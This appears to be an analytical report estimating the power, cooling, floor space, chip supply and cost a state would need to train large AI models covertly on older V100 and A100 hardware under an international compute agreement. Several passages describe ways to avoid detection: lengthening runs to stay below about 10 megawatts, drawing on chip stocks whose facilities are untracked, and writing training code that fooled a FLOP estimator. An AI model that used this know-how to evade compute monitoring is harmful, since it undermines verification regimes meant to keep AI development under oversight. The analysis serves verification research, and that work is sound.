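The newer GB300 does somewhat worse on a harder model. Nvidia reported in June 2026 that it reached 1,648 trillion FLOP/s per chip on DeepSeek-V3, which uses only some of its parameters for each token and requires chips to exchange a lot of data. At the GB300 rack's design power, that is 0.79 to 0.86 trillion FLOP per joule. Three months earlier, the same hardware had reached 1,298 trillion FLOP/s, and Nvidia attributes the whole gain to software. Nvidia lists earlier GB200 results on this model at 606 trillion FLOP/s. At that speed, a GB200 rack would do only about five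 times as much computation per joule as the V100s that trained GPT-3.

Nvidia published these speeds without power measurements. *Matching Workloads to Blackwell* (Zand, Nguyen and Runesha, 2026) measured both speed and power on eight-chip servers at the University of Chicago's computing center. The researchers trained ViT-Large, an image model with the same basic design as a language model, and sampled one chip's power 20 times a second. The B200 drew 93% of its rated 1,000 watts, and the B300 drew 92% of its rated 1,100. Blackwell chips come close to their rated power when training a suitable model, but these measurements exclude the rest of the server.

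The test also allows a direct comparison with the V100 at 16 bits, where the eight B200s processed 9,100 images per second. For the usual version of ViT-Large, which has about 304 million parameters and divides each image into 197 tokens, that is about 410 trillion FLOP/s per chip. Each B200 ran at 18% utilization, close to that of GPT-3's V100s, and did 0.44 trillion FLOP per joule. A V100 running at GPT-3's speed and drawing its rated 300 watts would do 0.082 trillion, so the B200 is 5.4 times as efficient, the same ratio as the chips' ratings give. The extra electricity that older chips need therefore seems to follow the ratings when both generations run at similar utilization.

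The table compares complete systems, without cooling.

| Training run | Number format | FLOP/s per chip (trillion) | Utilization | Watts per chip | Useful FLOP per joule (trillion) | Rated FLOP per joule (trillion) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V100, GPT-3 | 16-bit | 24.6 | 20% | 330, measured | 0.075 | 0.20 |
| A100, BLOOM | 16-bit | 99 | 32% | 451, measured | 0.22 | 0.37–0.43 |
| A100, LLaMA | 16-bit | 149 | 48% | 451, from BLOOM | 0.33 | 0.37–0.43 |
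| H100, Llama | 8-bit | 890 (estimate) | 45% | 959, measured on another model | 0.93 | 1.55 |
| GB200, Llama | 8-bit | 1,957 | 39% | 1,667, rated | 1.17 | 3.00 |
| GB300, DeepSeek-V3 | 8-bit | 1,648 | 33% | 1,917–2,083, rated | 0.79–0.86 | 2.40–2.62 |

### Why the measured penalty differs from the rated one

The next table compares the measured penalties with the rated ones. In each A100 range, the lower figure is based on LLaMA and the higher one on BLOOM.

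| Modern system, 8-bit | V100, rated | V100, measured | A100, rated | A100, measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 server | 7.8 | 12 | 3.9 | 2.8–4.2 |
| GB200 rack | 15 | 16 | 7.5 | 3.6–5.3 |
| GB300 rack | 12–13 | 11–12 | 6.0–6.5 | 2.4–3.9 |

The V100's measured penalty is clearly larger than its rated penalty only against the H100. Against the GB200, the V100's lower utilization doubles the penalty, but its servers' low power draw cuts it almost in half. The A100's measured penalty is smaller than its rated penalty against both Blackwell racks. Its utilization was higher in the LLaMA training run than on either rack and only slightly lower in the BLOOM run, while the A100 servers drew 54% to 62% of their estimated rating.

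Better power data could change the Blackwell comparisons. If a GB200 rack drew only 76% of its rated power, as the H100 servers did, the penalty would rise to 21 for the V100 and to between 4.7 and 7 for the A100.

The V100's small memory probably explains part of its low utilization. Training commonly takes about 16 bytes of memory per parameter, so a model of GPT-3's size needs 2.8 terabytes before counting intermediate results. That would fill 88 V100s with 32 gigabytes each, 35 A100s with 80 gigabytes or 15 B200s with 192 gigabytes. The more chips share one copy of the model, the more time they spend waiting for each other's results. Nvidia says the GB300 trains faster than the GB200 partly because its larger memory lets developers split a model among fewer chips.

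**Cluster size.** Adding chips to a job also raises its energy use. In Newkirk and colleagues' data, one server with eight H100s fine-tuned a 70-billion-parameter Llama model (trained the existing model a little further) in half an hour and used 3.4 kilowatt-hours. Eight servers took about five minutes and used 5.4 kilowatt-hours. With 64 servers, the job took about two minutes and used 12.1 kilowatt-hours, 3.6 times as much energy as on one server. Tschand and colleagues attribute such increases to the power used by network switches and the time chips spend communicating.

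This is an extreme case, because the job was far too small for 512 chips, and long training runs spread over many chips more efficiently. But a V100 cluster has to be very large to match modern chips. At the speed V100s reached in training GPT-3, 36 of them match one H100 in 8-bit training and 80 match one GB200, compared with 8 and 20 based on 16-bit ratings. GPT-3's 20% utilization already includes the time that 10,000 chips spent waiting for each other. Its 330 watts per chip may not include the switches between servers.

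GPT-3's training run is also a poor guide to what V100s could do now, because OpenAI used 2020 software and developers have since found many ways to keep chips busier. If a covert program reached 40% utilization on V100s at the same power, its penalty against the GB200 would fall from 16-fold to 8-fold. Software cannot add memory to the V100 or speed up its links, so 40% may be out of reach for a very large model. A smaller model that fits on a few chips would have a better chance.

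A small experiment from 2026 suggests that a V100's energy per FLOP is fairly predictable when the chip is busy. The experimenter trained 88 versions of a small language model on a machine with two V100s and tried to estimate each run's FLOP without seeing the code. A simple formula that used only the chips' energy and the run's duration had a median error of 12.9%, and adding data on memory and link traffic made the estimates worse. Replacing the formula with a small neural network reduced the error to 10.4%. Training code written to fool the estimator raised the median error to about 25%, and in the worst case the estimate was 41% too low. The result may not hold for a cluster of thousands of chips, because two chips in one machine avoid nearly all the delays of a large cluster.

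**Type of work.** Older chips can use little or no extra electricity for jobs other than training large models. Zand and colleagues found that a B200 ran most of their single-chip molecular simulations 1.8 to 2.7 times as fast as an A100. Its power rating is 2.5 times as high, so the two chips would use similar amounts of energy if both drew their rated power. In training a small model of how a protein moves, the B200 was only 1.4 times as fast as the A100, and the B300 was 3.2 times slower than the A100. They think this is because the job has many small operations that leave a large chip idle, and because the B300's software was still immature. If a covert program mainly trained small scientific models, training them on A100s might therefore use little or no extra electricity.

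## Machine rooms as built: racks, cooling and floor area

Based on rated figures, V100s need 7.5 times as much power as a GB200 rack to do the same 16-bit work, but they can need 90 times as many racks. The number of racks depends on the room as well as the chip, because a rack can hold only as many servers as the room can power and cool.

### Computation per rack

The 10-kilowatt DGX-2 server does 2 quadrillion FLOP/s (a quadrillion is 10^15) and is 44 centimeters high, according to Nvidia. Four fit in a tall rack, where they draw 40 kilowatts and do 8 quadrillion FLOP/s. If the room can power and cool only 10 kilowatts per rack, each rack holds one server and does 2 quadrillion. A GB200 rack does 180 quadrillion, 22 times as much as the full rack and 90 times as much as the rack with one server. These multiples are the ratio of computation per watt times the ratio of power per rack: 7.5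 × 3 for the full rack and 7.5 × 12 for the rack with one server.

Ordinary rooms are closer to the 10-kilowatt case. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* describes 10 kilowatts per rack as common in non-AI data centers. TechSpot gives 7 to 20 kilowatts for a typical rack, an average of 40 to 60 for high-end AI racks, and 120 to 140 for Nvidia's recent systems. These are round figures, not survey averages.

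Nvidia has shown that a room without water cooling can hold full racks of V100s. In 2019 it built a machine from 96 DGX-2H servers, which draw slightly more power than the DGX-2. Fifteen racks each held four servers and drew 44 kilowatts, and another 12 held three. Nvidia's design for customers put fewer servers in most racks, with two DGX-2s if the room's air did all the cooling and three if the racks had water-cooled doors. A 64-server machine took 34 racks with air alone and 24 with the doors, but the doors and extra servers doubled the weight each rack had to support, from 600 to 1,200 kilograms.

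The A100 does better because its server is smaller and more efficient. The DGX A100 has eight chips, does 2.5 quadrillion FLOP/s and draws at most 6.5 kilowatts, according to *DGX A100 SuperPOD*, a talk by Nvidia architect Houston. Nvidia's reference design fits 140 of these servers into 50 racks, including the network equipment. The parts list implies that 35 of the racks hold four servers each, at 26 kilowatts and 10 quadrillion FLOP/s per rack. A rack can hold five servers if the room can handle up to 32.5 kilowatts per rack, according to Data Center Frontier's *NVIDIA Unveils Beefed-Up AI Hardware for Data Centers*.

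The table gives 16-bit throughput for several ways of filling a rack.

| Contents of one rack | Rack power | Quadrillion FLOP/s | Racks to match one GB200 rack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 DGX-2 (V100) | 10 kW | 2 | 90 |
| 2 DGX-2 | 20 kW | 4 | 45 |
| 4 DGX-2 | 40 kW | 8 | 22 |
| 1 DGX A100 | 6.5 kW | 2.5 | 72 |
| 4 DGX A100 | 26 kW | 10 | 18 |
| 5 DGX A100 | 32.5 kW | 12.5 | 14 |
| 4 DGX H100 | 41 kW | 32 | 5.7 |
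| 4 DGX B300 (Blackwell) | 56 kW | 72 | 2.5 |
| GB200 rack | 120 kW | 180 | 1 |
| 8 DGX Rubin | 225 kW | 256 | 0.7 |

The power figures for the B300 and Rubin racks come from the B300 and Rubin editions of Nvidia's *DGX SuperPOD Architecture*. The Rubin throughput is based on the assumption that the chips have the same rating as those in the 72-chip rack.

Much of the GB200's advantage per rack comes from the rack itself. Four B300 servers in a standard rack do only 9 times as much computation as four DGX-2s, although the B300 and GB200 chips have similar ratings.

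An operator whose room has limited cooling can still run the same servers by spreading them across more racks, which takes more floor space. *Planning a Data Center Deployment*, Nvidia's guide for buyers of H100 servers, gives an example in which 32 servers draw 326 kilowatts whether they fill 8, 16 or 32 racks. Spreading servers out lengthens the network cables. Nvidia allows no more than 50 meters for the fast cables in its H100 design and warns that longer distances can slow the machine. Older, slower links may tolerate longer cables, but a very large V100 cluster in a low-density room would still be harder to connect.

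### How the heat gets out

Computers turn nearly all the electricity they use into heat. Chips do no mechanical work, and only a trace of the energy leaves as signals in network cables. Nvidia's planning guide lists the H100 server's power as 10,200 watts and its heat output as 34,804 British thermal units per hour, which equals 10,200 watts.

The amount of cooling needed therefore depends on power, not computation. A megawatt of V100s gives off as much heat as a megawatt of GB200s while doing less than a seventh of the work. Even idle chips need cooling. Summit, a V100 supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, drew about 2.5 megawatts when idle, according to a year of measurements in *Revealing Power, Energy and Thermal Dynamics of a 200PF Pre-Exascale Supercomputer* (Shin, Oles and colleagues, 2021).

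In the air-cooled version of Nvidia's V100 design, large air handlers blow cold air under a raised floor. The air rises through perforated tiles into a sealed aisle in front of the racks. The servers' fans pull it across the chips and blow it out the back. The hot air then returns to the air handlers, where chilled water cools it.

The volume of air flowing through a rack limits how much heat it can give off. In the H100 guide, Nvidia requires at least 4.4 cubic meters of air per minute for each kilowatt. At that rate, a rack with one DGX-2 needs 44 cubic meters per minute and a rack with four needs 178. A 120-kilowatt rack would need 533, with air entering at about 6 meters per second across the whole front of the rack.

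Water carries much more heat than the same volume of air. More than 4,000 gallons of water per minute, or about 15 cubic meters, removed 13 megawatts of heat from Summit, according to Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Summit by the Numbers* (2018). Removing that heat with air, at Nvidia's rate of airflow per kilowatt, would take about 58,000 cubic meters per minute.

Water can cool a rack through a radiator in its rear door or through cold plates on its chips. The radiator cools the hot air as it leaves the servers, and works with ordinary air-cooled servers, including the DGX-2. A cold plate is a metal plate with liquid flowing through it. In Summit, cold plates cooled the processors and rear-door radiators removed the heat from everything else. The water entered at 21°C and returned at 29 to 33°C, according to *Resource Management*, a set of slides by Rogers, the director of computing at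 Oak Ridge.

The heat then has to leave the building. A cooling tower evaporates some water outdoors, which cools the rest. A chiller works like a refrigerator, using electricity to move heat from the indoor water to a second water loop or the outside air. Summit needed only cooling towers for about 80% of the year, and chillers helped when the weather was too hot and humid. The towers used roughly half as much energy as chillers, according to Oak Ridge National Laboratory.

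This difference affects PUE. Shin and colleagues report that Summit's PUE averaged 1.11 in 2020 and 1.22 in summer. It rose to 1.3 in early February, when maintenance on the towers forced the plant to rely entirely on chillers. Rogers calculates that air-cooled equipment at Oak Ridge could average no better than 1.4. The same V100s would therefore need about a quarter more power in an air-cooled room there than with Summit's cooling.

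That quarter comes from the cooling system and the climate, not the V100 itself, but old servers leave an operator fewer cooling options. The DGX-2 needs air no warmer than 35°C, according to Nvidia's datasheet. Nvidia's *Hotter Than a Hot Tub* says the Rubin platform uses liquid for all its cooling, with coolant at 45°C. In most climates, outdoor air can cool a liquid to that temperature without a chiller.

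For the largest AI sites, Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) uses a ratio of about 1.3, between the American averages of 1.14 for AI facilities and 1.43 for all data centers. The 1.3 ratio compares a facility's power capacity with that of its computing equipment, so it probably includes cooling equipment that runs at full power only on the hottest days.

### V100 and A100 supercomputers

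Summit's racks were much denser than those of an ordinary V100 room. WikiChip lists 256 compute racks with 108 V100s each, plus 40 racks for storage and 18 for network switches. Each compute rack did 13.5 quadrillion FLOP/s, nearly seven times as much as a rack with one DGX-2. Matching Summit with one DGX-2 per rack would have taken 1,728 racks, not counting storage and switches.

WikiChip lists 59 kilowatts for each of Summit's compute racks, which is probably a rating, while Summit's peak of 13 megawatts works out to at most 51 kilowatts per compute rack. Its 27,648 V100s were rated at a combined 3.5 × 10^18 FLOP/s. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* gives a figure ten times higher in a footnote, but this appears to be an error, since only the lower figure fits the paper's comparison with a later machine.

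The table compares four machines using all their racks, except for Perlmutter, where it covers only the cabinets with A100s.

| Machine | Chips | Racks | Power | Power per rack | Quadrillion FLOP/s per rack | Cooling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's 2019 machine | 1,536 V100s | 32 | 1.13 MW | 35 kW | 6 | Air |
| Summit | 27,648 V100s | 314 | 13 MW, peak | 41 kW | 11 | Water |
| Selene | 4,480 A100s | 200 (estimate) | 2.65 MW, measured | 13 kW | 7 | Air |
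| Perlmutter | 7,168 A100s | 14 | 3.87 MW, rated | 276 kW | 160 | Liquid |

Nvidia lists its 2019 machine at 144 quadrillion FLOP/s, but the machine's 1,536 V100s at their rated speed come to 192 quadrillion. The table is based on the higher figure.

Selene, Nvidia's own A100 supercomputer, began with 280 servers and grew to 560, according to Nvidia's *Role of the New Machine*. The *Selene* entry in TOP500, a ranking of the world's fastest computers, lists the machine's power draw during a benchmark as 2,646 kilowatts. That is 4.7 kilowatts per server, well below the 6.5-kilowatt maximum. The estimate of 200 racks assumes that Nvidia followed its reference design throughout.

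Air-cooled servers are also quick to install. TechSpot's *Nvidia assembled the world's 7th fastest supercomputer in one month* describes Selene as standing in one large air-conditioned hall. Two technicians could install 20 servers in a shift, according to Houston, and a group of 140 servers took less than ten days. A covert program that already had the servers and a suitable hall could probably install them within weeks, but building new power and cooling equipment would take longer.

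Perlmutter, at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California, is an example of how densely A100s can be packed. *A Global Perspective on Supercomputer Power Provisioning* (Patki, Rountree and colleagues, 2025) lists 14 cabinets with a combined rating of 3,869 kilowatts. Each holds 512 A100s and performs 160 quadrillion FLOP/s, almost as much as a GB200 rack. The cabinets are considerably larger than standard racks, so they use floor space less efficiently than this comparison suggests. They also draw more than twice as much power as a GB200 rack.

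Perlmutter's density depends on servers designed for its liquid-cooled cabinets. To use such cabinets, a state with a stock of DGX A100s would have to move the chips to new circuit boards and fit them with cold plates, which would take engineering skill and specialized parts. Most covert programs would probably find it easier to use more racks.

The cooling system does not have to match the servers' full rating. Patki and colleagues compared the power supply of seven supercomputers with the power they actually used, and none reached the limit in the periods they studied. One was Sierra at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which had an 11-megawatt supply and used the same type of IBM server as Summit. The Italian operators of another, Marconi-100, installed 1.7 megawatts for a machine rated at 2.25.

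Those machines mostly ran scientific simulations, which often use less than half of the rated power. AI training uses a larger share. The H100 servers that Newkirk and colleagues studied averaged up to 76% of their rated power. An operator whose power supply was too small for training could limit the chips' power to avoid overloading it, but training would run somewhat slower.

### Machine floor, building and campus

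Floor area can mean the space the racks stand on, the room or building around them, or the whole site. Summit's equipment occupied 5,600 square feet, or 520 square meters. The US Department of Energy's *Oak Ridge National Lab (ORNL)* gives 9,400 square feet for the data center around it, while the laboratory itself gives 11,000. Using these larger areas cuts Summit's computation per square meter by 40% to 49%.

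The published areas for modern sites are for buildings and campuses. Epoch AI measured several from satellite images and construction plans. Colossus 1, xAI's data center in Memphis, has a main building of about 73,000 square meters on a 390,000-square-meter site. In March 2025 it had 200,000 chips of the H100's generation and needed about 300 megawatts, according to *Trends in AI Supercomputers*.

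The Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, which OpenAI uses, is much larger. The plans call for eight buildings with a total of 360,000 square meters, 1.2 gigawatts of power and a campus of 3.5 square kilometers. Dividing 1.2 gigawatts by 1.3 leaves about 920 megawatts for computing equipment, enough for about 6,150 GB200 racks at the 150 kilowatts per rack in Nvidia's design. These racks would do 1.1 × 10^21 FLOP/s at 16 bits and 2.2 × 10^21 at 8 bits, so Epoch AI's estimate of 2 × 10^21 FLOP/s for the site is probably an 8-bit figure.

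The next table uses the 16-bit figure. Three of its rows are estimates based on Summit's floor space of 1.66 square meters per rack, including aisles. An air-cooled room may need wider aisles.

| Site | Area covered | Square meters | Kilowatts per square meter | Quadrillion FLOP/s per square meter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One DGX-2 per rack (estimate) | Machine floor | 1.66 per rack | 6 | 1.2 |
| Summit, V100 | Machine floor | 520 | 25 | 6.6 |
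| Selene, A100 (estimate) | Machine floor | 330 | 8 | 4.2 |
| GB200 racks (estimate) | Machine floor | 1.66 per rack | 72 | 109 |
| Summit, V100 | Data center | 870–1,020 | 13–15 | 3.4–4.0 |
| Colossus 1, H100 | Main building | 73,000 | 4.1 | 2.7 |
| Abilene, GB200 | Main buildings | 360,000 | 3.3 | 3.1 |
| Colossus 1, H100 | Campus | 390,000 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Abilene, GB200 | Campus | 3,500,000 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

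Comparing one site's machine floor with another's whole campus can reverse the result. Summit's machine floor did about 20 times as much computation per square meter as the Abilene campus will, even though a GB200 rack does 13 times as much as one of Summit's compute racks. When only machine floor is counted, GB200 racks do about 16 times as much computation per square meter as Summit and 90 times as much as a room with one DGX-2 per rack.

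Two other large sites have no published building area. Epoch AI estimates that Colossus 2, also in Memphis, will reach 1.4 million H100-equivalents with more than a gigawatt of power. It estimates that Meta's Hyperion campus in Louisiana covers 11 square kilometers and will have a final capacity of about 5 million H100-equivalents. If that capacity is measured at 16-bit precision, Hyperion will do about 0.45 quadrillion FLOP/s per square meter of campus, close to the figure for Colossus 1.

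At Abilene, the racks and their aisles would take up about 10,000 square meters, or 3% of the main buildings' area. The rest is for electrical and cooling equipment, corridors, offices and any spare space. Matching the site's 16-bit throughput with DGX-2s would take about 230,000 square meters of machine floor at four servers per rack, or 920,000 at one per rack. With four servers per rack, the machine floor would fit within the area of Abilene's buildings if the operator could put enough power and cooling equipment elsewhere.

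The number of racks is a poor guide to the size of the whole building. If the space for electrical and cooling equipment grows in proportion to power, a V100 building would be larger than a GB200 building by a factor closer to the 7.5-fold difference in power use than to the 22-fold or 90-fold difference in racks. Outdoor cooling equipment, the part most visible from above, would also grow with power.

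## A worked estimate of power, cooling, space and money

Hardware equivalent to 10,000 H100s draws about 49 megawatts if made up of V100s and 6.6 megawatts if made up of GB200s. This is 625 times the limit of 16 H100-equivalents in MIRI's draft agreement, so hiding it would be a serious violation. It is still less than a thousandth of the world's total, which had passed 15 million H100-equivalents when Epoch AI published *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*.

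### Power for 10,000 H100-equivalents

Ten thousand H100s have a combined 16-bit peak of 9.89 × 10^18 FLOP/s. Dividing this by the peak of another chip gives the number of those chips that would match them. For the V100, in 16-chip DGX-2 servers:

9.89 × 10^18 FLOP/s ÷ 1.25 × 10^14 FLOP/s per chip = 79,120 V100s

79,120 V100s ÷ 16 per server = 4,945 servers

4,945 servers × 10 kilowatts = 49.5 megawatts of IT power

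The table repeats the calculation for other hardware, using 6.5 kilowatts for an eight-chip A100 server, 10.2 for an eight-chip H100 server and 120 for a GB200 rack. The two PUE values are the 2023 American averages for AI facilities (1.14) and all data centers (1.43).

| Hardware | Chips | Servers or racks | IT power | IT kilowatts per H100-equivalent | Total power, PUE 1.14 | Total power, PUE 1.43 |
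|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V100, DGX-2 | 79,120 | 4,945 servers | 49.5 MW | 4.9 | 56.4 MW | 70.7 MW |
| V100, DGX-1 | 79,120 | 9,890 servers | 34.6 MW | 3.5 | 39.5 MW | 49.5 MW |
| A100 | 31,700 | 3,962 servers | 25.8 MW | 2.6 | 29.4 MW | 36.8 MW |
| H100 | 10,000 | 1,250 servers | 12.8 MW | 1.3 | 14.5 MW | 18.2 MW |
| GB200 | 3,960 | 55 racks | 6.6 MW | 0.66 | 7.5 MW | 9.4 MW |

The DGX-1 is an older Nvidia server with eight V100s and a maximum draw of 3.5 kilowatts. It needs 30% less power than the DGX-2 for the same rated throughput, partly because it lacks the DGX-2's 12 switches. Without them, its chips exchange data more slowly, so some of the saving would probably disappear in training a large model.

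*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates that 5,000 H100s need about 6 megawatts. At that rate, 10,000 would need about 12 megawatts, somewhat less than the 14.5 in the table.

A working Chinese site falls between the A100 and the H100 in power used per unit of computing. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* describes a data center in Inner Mongolia that runs on Huawei's Ascend chips. It has an estimated 81,000 H100-equivalents and 170 megawatts of IT power, or 2.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent. Epoch AI counts H100-equivalents by 8-bit throughput, so the comparison is approximate.

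China's data centers also use more electricity for cooling than the American averages suggest. According to Carbon Brief's *How China is managing the rising energy demand from data centres*, their average PUE was 1.48 at the end of a three-year plan that began in 2021, and the government then set a target of 1.25 for large sites by 2025. The DGX-2 facility would need 73 megawatts at a PUE of 1.48 and 62 megawatts at 1.25.

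### Heat and floor area

The cooling system has to remove 49.5 megawatts of heat from the DGX-2s and 6.6 from the GB200s. At the Summit supercomputer's rate of water flow per megawatt, that takes about 57 cubic meters of water per minute for the DGX-2s and 8 for the GB200s. Cooling the DGX-2s with air alone would take about 218,000 cubic meters of air per minute.

The next table gives two estimates of floor area. The machine floor area is the number of racks times Summit's 1.66 square meters per rack. The whole building's area is total power at a PUE of 1.14, divided by 3.3 to 4.1 kilowatts per square meter, the power density of the main buildings at Abilene and Colossus 1. The building estimates do not depend on how tightly the operator packs the racks.

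| Contents of each rack | Racks | Machine floor | Whole building |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 DGX-2 | 4,945 | 8,200 m² | 13,800–17,100 m² |
| 4 DGX-2 | 1,236 | 2,050 m² | 13,800–17,100 m² |
| 4 DGX-1 | 2,473 | 4,100 m² | 9,600–12,000 m² |
| 4 DGX A100 | 991 | 1,640 m² | 7,200–8,900 m² |
| 4 DGX H100 | 313 | 520 m² | 3,500–4,400 m² |
| GB200 rack | 55 | 90 m² | 1,800–2,300 m² |

Storage and networking racks would add to the machine floor. Even so, 79,000 chips in about 2,000 square meters is a realistic density for a purpose-built room. The Sugon 8000, a Chinese cluster of 100,000 AI chips, occupies a hall of about that size, according to *China or US, who has the ticket to the finals* (Li, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times.

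The V100s would need a building of 14,000 to 17,000 square meters, the size of a large warehouse, while the GB200 version would fit in a building the size of a supermarket. A state that wanted to avoid new construction could spread the V100s across several existing buildings, but each would need its own power supply and cooling equipment, and poor links between them would slow training.

### Could a state gather the chips?

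A facility ten times larger, with 100,000 H100-equivalents, would need 791,000 V100s or 317,000 A100s. In DGX-2 servers, the V100s would draw 495 megawatts before cooling and 564 to 707 megawatts with cooling. The A100s would draw 294 to 368 megawatts with cooling, while the same capacity in GB200s would draw 75 to 94 megawatts.

No state could plausibly gather that many V100s. Epoch AI estimates that the number of installed V100s peaked at about 880,000 (1.1 × 10^20 FLOP/s) and had fallen to about 650,000 by late 2024. A state would therefore need 90% of the V100s in use at the peak, which is more than were left in late 2024.

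The number of V100s that still work depends heavily on how long chips last. Epoch AI assumes an average life of five years, with a standard deviation of 1.5 years. Given its estimates of when the V100s entered service, only about 100,000 would still work at the end of 2026, barely enough for the smaller facility of 10,000 H100-equivalents. An average life of nine years, the upper end of the range Epoch AI considers, would leave about 770,000. The longer life may be more accurate, because the failure rates behind these averages include faults that did not destroy the chip, and because chips in storage avoid most of the wear.

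A100s are more plentiful. Epoch AI's installed-stock series implies that there were about 2.6 million in late 2024, and the bigger facility's 317,000 would be 12% of them. That total may be too high. The series implies that owners added about 2.1 million A100s in 2022 and 2023, but Epoch AI's database of chip sales puts Nvidia's sales at only about 1 million for those years, including a version for China. The series assigns Nvidia's revenue to chips according to their share of known large clusters, which could miss cheaper chips in smaller installations. If the real stock were half as large, the bigger facility would need about a quarter of it.

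China is the most relevant case because it is the country most often proposed as the other party to an agreement with the United States. Nvidia sold about 121,000 A800s there in 2022 and 2023. The A800 is an A100 with slower links, which Nvidia designed to comply with American export rules. These chips amount to about 38,000 H100-equivalents, so a quarter of them would fill the smaller facility. The larger facility, with 100,000 H100-equivalents, would also need A100s that Chinese companies bought before the rules took effect. If China bought a fifth of the A100s sold until then, the same share it bought of Nvidia's data center products a little later, it would have at most about 260,000 of them. The program would have to take five sixths of the combined A800s and A100s from the companies that own them.

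Many owners are still using their A100s. Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026) counted 15,327 research papers that mention the A100, about as many as a year earlier, while mentions of the V100 fell by 34%. A government could therefore collect retired V100s without anyone missing them, but taking hundreds of thousands of A100s would disrupt universities and companies, and many people would know.

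A smaller collection might not show up in records. Koopmanschap and Barten note that Epoch AI has identified the facilities that house only 15% of the world's leading AI chips, though it can trace far more of them to an owner. A stock of 32,000 A100s, equivalent to 10,000 H100s, could easily be among the chips whose facilities Epoch AI has not identified.

### The energy for 10^25 FLOP

A covert program needs to finish particular training runs, so a fixed job is often more informative than a fixed number of chips. A run of 10^25 FLOP is ten times the size that the MIRI draft bans and about three times the size of DeepSeek-V3's. At 35% utilization, between the rates of the GPT-3 and LLaMA runs, DGX-2 servers would use:

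0.20 × 10^12 FLOP per joule × 0.35 = 7 × 10^10 useful FLOP per joule

10^25 FLOP ÷ 7 × 10^10 FLOP per joule = 1.43 × 10^14 joules, or 39.7 gigawatt-hours

The same calculation gives 27.8 gigawatt-hours for DGX-1 servers, 20.7 for A100s, 10.2 for H100s and 5.3 for GB200 racks. Cooling at a PUE of 1.14 raises the DGX-2 figure to 45.2 gigawatt-hours.

Scaling up the energy that OpenAI measured for GPT-3's training run gives 37 gigawatt-hours without cooling, close to the estimate for DGX-2 servers.

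Forty gigawatt-hours is tiny on a national scale. China generated 10.6 trillion kilowatt-hours of electricity in 2025, 2.4 times as much as the United States (Yew and Wen, 2026, *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage*). At that rate, it generates 40 gigawatt-hours about every two minutes. For a country that generates 20 billion kilowatt-hours a year, the same amount would be 0.2% of annual output.

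### Trading time for power

Running a job over a longer period takes fewer chips and less power, but the same amount of energy. The 10^25 FLOP job takes 33 days on 10,000 H100-equivalents. The table shows the total power, including cooling at a PUE of 1.14, for that run and two longer ones.

| Hardware | IT energy | Power over 33 days | Power over 100 days | Power over a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
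| V100, DGX-2 | 39.7 GWh | 56.4 MW | 18.8 MW | 5.2 MW |
| V100, DGX-1 | 27.8 GWh | 39.5 MW | 13.2 MW | 3.6 MW |
| A100 | 20.7 GWh | 29.4 MW | 9.8 MW | 2.7 MW |
| H100 | 10.2 GWh | 14.5 MW | 4.9 MW | 1.3 MW |
| GB200 | 5.3 GWh | 7.5 MW | 2.5 MW | 0.7 MW |

A year-long run on V100s draws about as much power as a 100-day run on H100s. It needs about 7,250 chips, compared with 26,500 for a 100-day run on V100s. Outside observers have trouble spotting data centers smaller than roughly 10 megawatts. A V100 run would stay below that level if it lasted longer than about 190 days, and an A100 run would already be below it at about 100 days.

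Even on a slower run, the old hardware would be more conspicuous than the new. GB200s would draw 2.5 megawatts to finish the job in 100 days, while DGX-2 servers drawing the same power would need about 750 days.

Failures would not make the longer run much harder. Epoch AI's range of lifespans is based on two sets of data, one with a failure per chip every 2.9 years and the other with one every nine years. The job takes about 7,250 V100-years, so it would involve 800 to 2,500 failures whether it took 100 days or a year. Not every failure would require a new chip, but a program with only a few thousand V100s would need plenty of spares.

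How much the delay matters depends on how quickly everyone else progresses. Taking a year instead of 100 days postpones the finished model by 265 days. By then, Nvidia's newest chips would be about 40% faster, based on the doubling time of 1.43 years in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter would roughly double, based on the growth of 2.5 times a year in Epoch AI's *AI chips*. If the FLOP needed for a given capability fell by a factor of three each year, a competitor who started late and finished on the same day could match the model with less than half the computation.

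These losses matter most without an agreement. If other countries had stopped large training runs, a covert program that took a year could still finish ahead of them. Better training methods would also help the covert program, which could wait for them or adopt them partway through. But a longer run gives insiders and investigators more time to expose the program.

### What the electricity and the building cost

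Electricity is cheap compared with the rest of the facility. Fortune (2026) reports prices as low as 5 cents per kilowatt-hour in Ningxia and Gansu, in western China, and 25 cents in Beijing or Shanghai. Caixin Global (2025) reports a much smaller gap, with subsidized prices of 0.35 to 0.36 yuan (about 5 cents) in western and northern regions and over 0.6 yuan (about 8 cents) elsewhere. The 25-cent figure may therefore be unrepresentative, perhaps because it is a peak price, but it works as an upper bound.

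At 5.6 cents per kilowatt-hour, the subsidized price in several Chinese provinces, electricity for the 10^25 FLOP job would cost $2.5 million on DGX-2s and about $340,000 on GB200s, including cooling. At 25 cents, it would cost $11.3 million and $1.5 million. An extra few million dollars would not stop a state that considered the model important.

New buildings cost much more, with a common rule of thumb being $10 million per megawatt of IT power, including electrical and cooling equipment. As a rough check, we can use the Horinger site, whose capital cost Epoch AI estimates at $6.4 billion. Epoch AI prices the Ascend 910C, one of the two chips used there, at $20,000 and rates it at about 0.77 H100-equivalents. If the site used only 910Cs, its 81,000 H100-equivalents would cost $2.1 billion. Adding servers and networks at the ratios Epoch AI uses for large clusters brings the hardware to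 $4.2 billion, which leaves $2.2 billion for everything else, or $13 million per megawatt. The other chip, the 910B, costs more for the same throughput, so the real remainder is probably smaller and closer to the rule of thumb.

The next table shows the cost of the facility of 10,000 H100-equivalents, assuming the state already owns the V100s and A100s with their servers and networks. The electricity cost is for one year at full rated power, with a PUE of 1.14.

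| Hardware | Buying the hardware | New building at $10 million per MW | Electricity per year at 5.6 cents | Electricity per year at 25 cents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V100, DGX-2 | already owned | $495 million | $28 million | $123 million |
| A100 | already owned | $258 million | $14 million | $64 million |
| H100 | $504 million | $128 million | $7 million | $32 million |
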